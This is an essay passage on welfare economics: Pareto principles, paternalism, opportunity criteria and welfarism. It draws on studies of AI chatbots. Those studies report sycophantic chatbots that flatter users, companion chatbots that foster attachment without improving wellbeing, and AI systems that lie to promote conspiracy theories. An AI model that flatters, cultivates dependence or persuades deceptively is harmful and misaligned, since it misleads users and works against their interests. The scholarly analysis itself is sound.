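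Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who received disapproval. But they also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use the chatbot again.

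These ratings are direct evidence about preferences, and they suggest why training on approval could produce flattery. The evidence about wellbeing is weaker, because an apology might benefit the other person more than the user, and the experiments did not follow participants' lives afterwards. The experiments also used a disapproving chatbot for comparison instead of a neutral one, so part of the difference may come from criticism.

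In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They did not know which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to give as a reason that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but not more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

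In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a group that used none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, while those with the neutral one rated theirs at 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and the type of chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional wellbeing.

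The longer study is therefore some evidence that flattery is worse for people in one part of life. The loss is small, and participants also felt better after individual conversations with the flattering chatbot, which a hedonist would count in its favour. The people who chose between chatbots were not the people whose satisfaction fell, so the two studies do not show that anyone preferred what was worse for them. The preference was also not unanimous. If 45.4 per cent of a group would rather have another chatbot, preference-Pareto does not rank the flattering one higher, but a company that trains on average ratings might still choose it.

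### Wanting more without benefiting

Companion chatbots offer a closer test of whether a system can create demand for itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme the model was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

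The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the health measures combine standard questionnaires on matters such as depression, loneliness and social connection.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found the first conversation | +11 points |
| How engaging they found the twentieth | +4 points |
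| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after a month | No detectable difference |
| Social health after a month | No detectable difference |

This study measured both preference and wellbeing. People became more attached to the warm chatbots and more interested in having such companions, but they enjoyed the conversations less over time and their health did not improve. A single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in AI companions a month later, so repeated use seems to have created the demand. A company that cited this demand as proof of the product's value would face the narrower version of Galbraith's objection.

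Individual responses varied widely around the averages. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and 45.2 per cent came to both want and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person develops the first pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The results suggest that wanting to keep using a chatbot is poor evidence of benefiting from it. They don't establish that the warm chatbots were worse for people, because the study found no average harm to health from the warmth itself.

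*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found a change in what people wanted without a measurable benefit. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players after one week (1.95 compared with 1.46) and after two (1.94 compared with 1.49). Chatbot use had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The desire was for contact with other people, which could be a healthy result or a sign that the chatbot left something missing, and an evaluator couldn't tell which from the preference alone.

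### How much can AI systems change people's minds?

The strongest evidence of influence comes from experiments on open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, elite competitive debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

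Much of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The policy experiments measured opinions and the donation experiment measured behaviour, so neither shows whether the participants were better off. A donor may gladly accept a cost to help others, as the rich residents who supported the clinic did.

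This sort of influence may be closer to persuasion than to manipulation. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect fell sharply when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The influence therefore did not depend on hiding its purpose, so it passes that part of Colburn's test.

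Secret persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

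The secret arguments may have had little effect partly because the topic seldom came up. The experiment also concerned a political opinion, not people's wellbeing or their wish to keep using the chatbot, so it does not conflict with the results on companions. But it is evidence against assuming that a chatbot can secretly give its users any preference. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. These findings fit fairly well with Hayek's claim that no single influence determines people's tastes.

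Open persuasion can still mislead people if the reasons are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Some systems argued for the theory and others against it, and most were allowed to lie. Both kinds changed people's beliefs substantially. People who heard arguments for the theory rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against it.

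These participants resemble Bob, because the influence that misled them also made them view its source more favourably. Their ratings are evidence that they approved of the AI, and their new beliefs are evidence that they were in error, but Costello and colleagues did not measure their wellbeing. A later correction reversed the change in belief. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Such an instruction restricts how a system may influence people, and a developer can use it without deciding which of a person's possible selves should judge the result.

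## What a principle about wellbeing requires

Suppose a town council uses its only public hall as a free cinema and could turn it into a free evening college. The change would affect every resident in the same way. The table shows scores from 0 to 10 for each resident's life in three respects.

| | With the cinema | With the college |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 6 |
| Friendship | 5 | 5 |

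All the residents now prefer the cinema. If they knew what the college would teach them and how much they would enjoy each kind of evening, they would all prefer the college.

Actual-preference Pareto ranks the cinema higher, and the council can find this out by asking people. Welfare-Pareto can't rank the two without an account of wellbeing. If wellbeing is pleasure, the cinema is better for everyone. If it is the satisfaction of informed preferences, the college is better for everyone. On an objective-list theory, the answer depends on how the three goods are weighted. The college wins by 17 points to 14 if they have equal weight, but the cinema wins by 42 to 41 if pleasure has five times the weight of each of the others.

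Someone must also apply the chosen account. Baujard separates the theory that justifies a notion of wellbeing from the measure officials use in practice, and cites Willem van der Deijl's argument that some theories require too much data to guide policy. An evaluator who defines wellbeing by informed preferences can't teach every resident about the college before asking what they want. She might count how many people return after a trial class, but she would then have to judge how closely attendance matches what residents would want if informed.

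### When every account agrees

A cautious evaluator could avoid choosing between accounts of wellbeing by ranking x above y only if x is better for everyone on every serious account. Removing lead from the town's water would probably rank above leaving it in, since lead poisoning is bad on almost every account. The rule also can't produce a cycle if none of the accounts does. If they all rank x above y and y above z, they all rank x above z.

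But the rule leaves the cinema and the college unranked, because the hedonist disagrees with the others. Disagreement between accounts about a single resident is enough to block a ranking, even if only one account differs, so the rule would probably also leave the options unranked in many choices between comfort and achievement, or between a longer life and a more enjoyable one.

The result also depends on which accounts she takes seriously, since adding an account can remove rankings but never create them. The Happier Lives Institute describes life satisfaction, a person's judgement of how her life is going overall, as a fourth account in addition to the usual three. Suppose a reading course would make all the residents happier and better informed, and they would all want it if they knew this. They would still rate their lives at seven out of ten, because they compare themselves with their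 neighbours. The cautious rule ranks the course higher under the usual three accounts, but not once life satisfaction is added.

Hersch points out in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that where all the theories agree, any one of them would give the right verdict. The cautious rule is still useful, because an evaluator has to consult all the theories to discover that they agree. But when they disagree, the evaluator needs more than this rule. Hersch argues in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that people can agree about wellbeing more easily for public policy than in general, because policy raises a narrower range of questions.

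His own compromise takes one requirement from each family of theories. Something contributes to a person's wellbeing only if she experiences it, she endorses it, and it is really happening. He compares this to choosing volleyball for three friends to watch when one wants a ball game, another wants no physical contact and the third wants teams. On this account, a researcher whose work leads to a cure gains nothing from that success if she never hears about it.

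The compromise doesn't settle the council's choice, because the residents would endorse and really experience both kinds of evening. The council would still have to compare them. Hersch also says that his account doesn't have to be true, only useful for policy. The account may therefore help a council decide what to do without establishing which option is better for anyone.

### The charge of paternalism

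Someone who ranks the college higher on behalf of people who all prefer the cinema invites the charge of paternalism. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, state a condition that would rule this out. Let w(a, R) be the wellbeing of a person with preferences R in circumstances a, which include such things as her income and health. Their "deference principle" is:

w(a, R) ≥ w(b, R) if and only if a person with preferences R likes a at least as much as b.

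If a person prefers a to b but a planner scores b higher, she replaces his judgement of what makes his life go well with her own. Adler and Decancq think this violates his autonomy. But they first launder his preferences to correct misinformation and inconsistency, and perhaps to remove sadism, so their principle would not protect the residents' uninformed liking for the cinema.

The charge is more serious when preferences are unanimous. When an evaluator sides with most residents against a few, some of them agree with her, but nobody in the town agrees with her about the college. Her errors also affect everyone at once. Suppose a thousand people choose between two diets, one of which is better for all of them, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly. About 800 will be right, and there is almost no chance that all of them will be wrong. An expert with a 90 per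 cent chance of being right would do better on average if she chose for everyone, but there would be a 10 per cent chance that all thousand got the worse diet. The evaluator may also have interests of her own, as when an official who declares the college better hopes to run it.

One reply is that calling an option better does not give anyone the right to impose it, as with the town of smokers. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, counts an intervention as paternalistic if it interferes with people's autonomy without their explicit consent and mainly aims to benefit them. An evaluator who only publishes her ranking does not meet these conditions, because she does not interfere with anyone.

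This reply is less reassuring when a ranking is used directly to make a decision. Adler and Decancq want wellbeing scores for a procedure that governments can use to evaluate policies. The council has only one hall, so if it converted the hall because of the evaluator's score, it would be overriding the residents, even if it never forced anyone to attend a class. It could avoid this by giving the residents the evaluator's reasons and letting them vote.

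Fumagalli adds that people who judge welfare by informed preferences need not treat welfare as the only goal of policy, and can also respect autonomy and consent. For example, they might accept a short compulsory cooling-off period before a large purchase but reject subliminal advertising even if it benefited people. He also notes that people often know more about their own welfare than outsiders do.

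An evaluator's fallibility is a good reason for her to hesitate, but it doesn't make the cinema better. The residents can be wrong too, and their preference is evidence that she should weigh against her own evidence. Because she might be self-serving, she should also be open. Baujard describes a "transparency requirement", under which experts make clear which values and notion of wellbeing their recommendations depend on. An official could still lie about her motives, but residents who reject her account of wellbeing would know they could also reject her conclusion.

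### What people see as good for them

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that policy should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, and that governments should not choose an account of wellbeing for their citizens. These "personal welfare values" might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. Their view, "pragmatic subjectivism", is subjectivist only about policy, so someone who thinks wellbeing is objective can accept it.

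Personal welfare values differ from bare preferences. Mongin's smoker prefers to go on smoking, but his welfare values favour stopping because he thinks it would be better for him. The rich residents who want the clinic for the poor do not see it as good for themselves, so their support would not count as a welfare value. Under a unanimity test based on welfare values, a town of convinced hedonists would keep its cinema, while a town where everyone thought learning did them more good than pleasure would get the college, even if everyone in both towns now preferred the cinema. The test would not rank the two options in a town with both kinds of people.

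Hersch makes three criticisms of the proposal. First, Haybron and Tiberius mostly discuss matters such as health and freedom from suffering, which all the main theories treat as important and on which they would all give the same advice. Second, beyond those matters, officials need a way to tell a person's welfare values from her other values, and Haybron and Tiberius leave this problem for another occasion. Third, they assume that people are seldom badly mistaken about what is good for them. Hersch objects that nobody can check this without a standard of what is good for people, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. For instance, someone might wrongly believe that refusing all medical treatment is good for her.

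Haybron and Tiberius could answer that their main reason is respect for citizens, whether or not citizens are right. This seems the better defence, but it turns the proposal into a principle of authority. The defence would explain why a council should follow its residents' idea of a good life, but not why doing so makes their lives better. It also does little to help a girl who, because of deprivation, doesn't think of education as good for her.

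### Judging by opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden uses neither preferences nor wellbeing scores. He holds that having more options is good for a person, whether or not her choices are consistent. Joe, who may have no settled preference between cake and fruit, still benefits from being able to choose either. Sugden addresses his recommendations to individuals rather than to a planner who judges for everyone, and each individual must be able to see the recommendations as serving her own interests.

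According to Fumagalli's account of the criterion, one policy gives a person more opportunity than another if it offers her every option that the other does, plus something she might conceivably want to choose. Suppose an outside grant would let the town build a second hall. Each resident's evening options would then be:

| Policy | Options |
|---|---|
| Keep the cinema | Cinema |
| Replace it with the college | College |
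| Build a second hall | Cinema or college |

The second hall gives everyone more opportunity than either of the other policies. But the criterion doesn't rank the cinema against the college, because neither set of options contains the other.

Fumagalli objects that many sets of options can't be compared for this reason. Counting options doesn't help much, since ten nearly identical films may add less to a set than one evening class. To judge how different two options are, an economist usually needs to know something about people's preferences, which Sugden wants to leave out of the measurement.

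More options can also make people worse off. Suppose two people fish in a lake with lines and catch three tonnes each. The law then allows nets. If only one of them uses nets, that person will catch four tonnes and the other will catch one. If both use nets, each will catch two. Each does better with nets whatever the other does, so both will use them and catch less than before. Sugden could reply that their opportunities haven't grown, because neither can now count on catching three tonnes. He accepts that each person's options depend on what others choose. But an evaluator would then have to predict those choices, which requires knowing what people want.

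Addiction raises a different problem. A gambler may ask a casino to ban her because she knows she will want to return. Sugden's ideal is a "responsible agent", who identifies with all her past, present and future actions and treats whatever she comes to want as her own preference. He places no value on the opportunity to restrict one's later opportunities, and regards cases such as addiction as exceptional. Fumagalli replies that people often restrict themselves in this way, and that it is unclear why the self who acts should take priority over the self who plans.

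Fumagalli also criticises the criterion's starting point, which is whatever people own now. If a family's land was stolen a generation ago, returning it would reduce the present owner's options, so the criterion could not recommend it. Neither version of the Pareto principle favours either outcome if the owner objects and would lose by returning the land. But Fumagalli points out that someone who relies on preferences can drop the requirement of unanimity and justify a policy that satisfies most people without seriously harming the rest. Sugden can't do this while requiring that a policy serve each person's interests.

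### Equal shares and different tastes

Objective accounts of wellbeing seem well suited to judging inequality. If Rosa has less schooling and less health care than Felix, an evaluator can call her more deprived without asking what either of them wants. Moving some of each good from Felix to Rosa also seems to be an improvement, as long as he still has at least as much of both as she does. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) prove in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* that this modest rule conflicts with weak preference-Pareto.

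Suppose Rosa cares three times as much about a class as about a doctor's visit, and Felix cares three times as much about a visit as about a class. Below, (9, 1) means nine classes and one visit. The scores below represent each person's own preferences and don't show who is better off.

| Distribution | Rosa's share | Felix's share | Rosa's score | Felix's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 1) | (12, 8) | 28 | 36 |
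| B | (10, 4) | (11, 5) | 34 | 26 |
| C | (8, 12) | (1, 9) | 36 | 28 |
| D | (5, 11) | (4, 10) | 26 | 34 |

The two principles together rank the distributions in a circle:

1. In A, Rosa has less of both goods. Moving one class and three visits from Felix to her produces B, so B is better than A.
2. Both people prefer A to D, so A is better than D.
3. In C, Felix has less of both goods. Moving three classes and one visit from Rosa to him produces D, so D is better than C.
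4. Both people prefer C to B, so C is better than B.

B is therefore better than A, which is better than D, which is better than C, which is better than B. Using the transfer rule only when people disagree doesn't remove this cycle, because Rosa and Felix disagree about both transfers.

The example works only if the total supply can vary, since A and B contain 21 classes and 9 visits while C and D contain 9 classes and 21 visits. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the principles are compatible when there are only two people and the supply is fixed. With three or more people, the principles conflict even if the supply is fixed.

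A simpler clash arises if an evaluator ignores who gets which share. Suppose Rosa has (2, 9) and Felix has (9, 2). If they had (8, 1) and (1, 8) instead, the larger share of each good would fall from nine to eight and the smaller from two to one. The evaluator would see this as a loss, but both people would prefer it, because each would get more of the good that matters more to them. Each person's score would rise from 15 to 25.

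Whether the circle also arises for welfare-Pareto depends on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is the number of classes plus the number of visits, Rosa is better off in D than in A and Felix is worse off, so welfare-Pareto does not rank A and D. It doesn't rank B and C either, so the circle disappears. But the evaluator must then disregard that both people prefer A to D. If wellbeing consists in satisfying informed preferences, and Rosa and Felix are well informed, A is better than D for both of them and the circle returns.

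Fleurbaey and Trannoy conclude that comparisons based only on people's shares are useful when evaluators either lack information about preferences or should not use it. In many countries, for instance, no market reveals how much people value postgraduate education. A black market in kidneys reveals something about how willing poor people are to sell one, but Fleurbaey and Trannoy doubt we would want to count that when judging welfare.

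### Information other than wellbeing

Even a perfect measure of wellbeing might leave out something that matters. According to Baujard, Sen introduced the term "welfarism" in the late 1970s to bring out difficulties in welfare economics. A welfarist can value rights and freedom only for what they do for people's wellbeing. Sen objects that they may also matter in themselves.

Suppose two towns have the same mayor, elected in the first and appointed by a distant official in the second, and every resident of one town has a counterpart in the other whose life goes equally well. Pareto indifference for wellbeing implies that the two arrangements are equally good. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake must reject that conclusion, and with it the strong form of welfare-Pareto. Anyone who accepts Pareto indifference for wellbeing already accepts welfarism within a society, because under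 this condition, nothing can make one state better than another when everyone's wellbeing is the same.

The weak form allows an evaluator to use self-government to break a tie, but Kaplow and Shavell's theorem limits how much more weight she can give it without violating the principle. The weak form can also conflict directly with rights. Suppose a postmaster secretly opens every letter in a town and uses what he learns to prevent thefts. Everyone is slightly better off, and nobody finds out. Weak welfare-Pareto ranks this above leaving the letters sealed.

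*Welfarism* (Ng 1981) defends welfarism against Sen by treating bans on torture and protections of liberty as "non-basic" value judgements, which are justified by their effects on wellbeing. On this view, people are right to distrust the postmaster, because officials who may open letters will usually abuse the power. This explains why a town should have a strict rule against opening letters, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who knows that this postmaster never did any harm.

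Her opponents can also follow Ng (1990), who limits welfarism to the moral assessment of consequences. A welfarist can then accept that the postmaster wronged everyone by opening their letters, while holding that the results were better. Ng also distinguishes "preference welfarism" from "welfare welfarism", and the difference matters here. If the residents would object on learning the truth, an evaluator who counts informed preferences can side with them, even though the secret made their lives go better. But her judgment would depend on their concern for privacy, and she would have no grounds for defending privacy if they didn't care about it.

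Limiting welfarism to consequences works best if the wrong lies only in the postmaster's act. Someone who thinks a town is worse when an official secretly reads all its letters counts the violation among the consequences, so she must reject even weak welfare-Pareto. She can still treat an improvement in everyone's life as a strong reason to prefer a state when nobody's rights are at stake.
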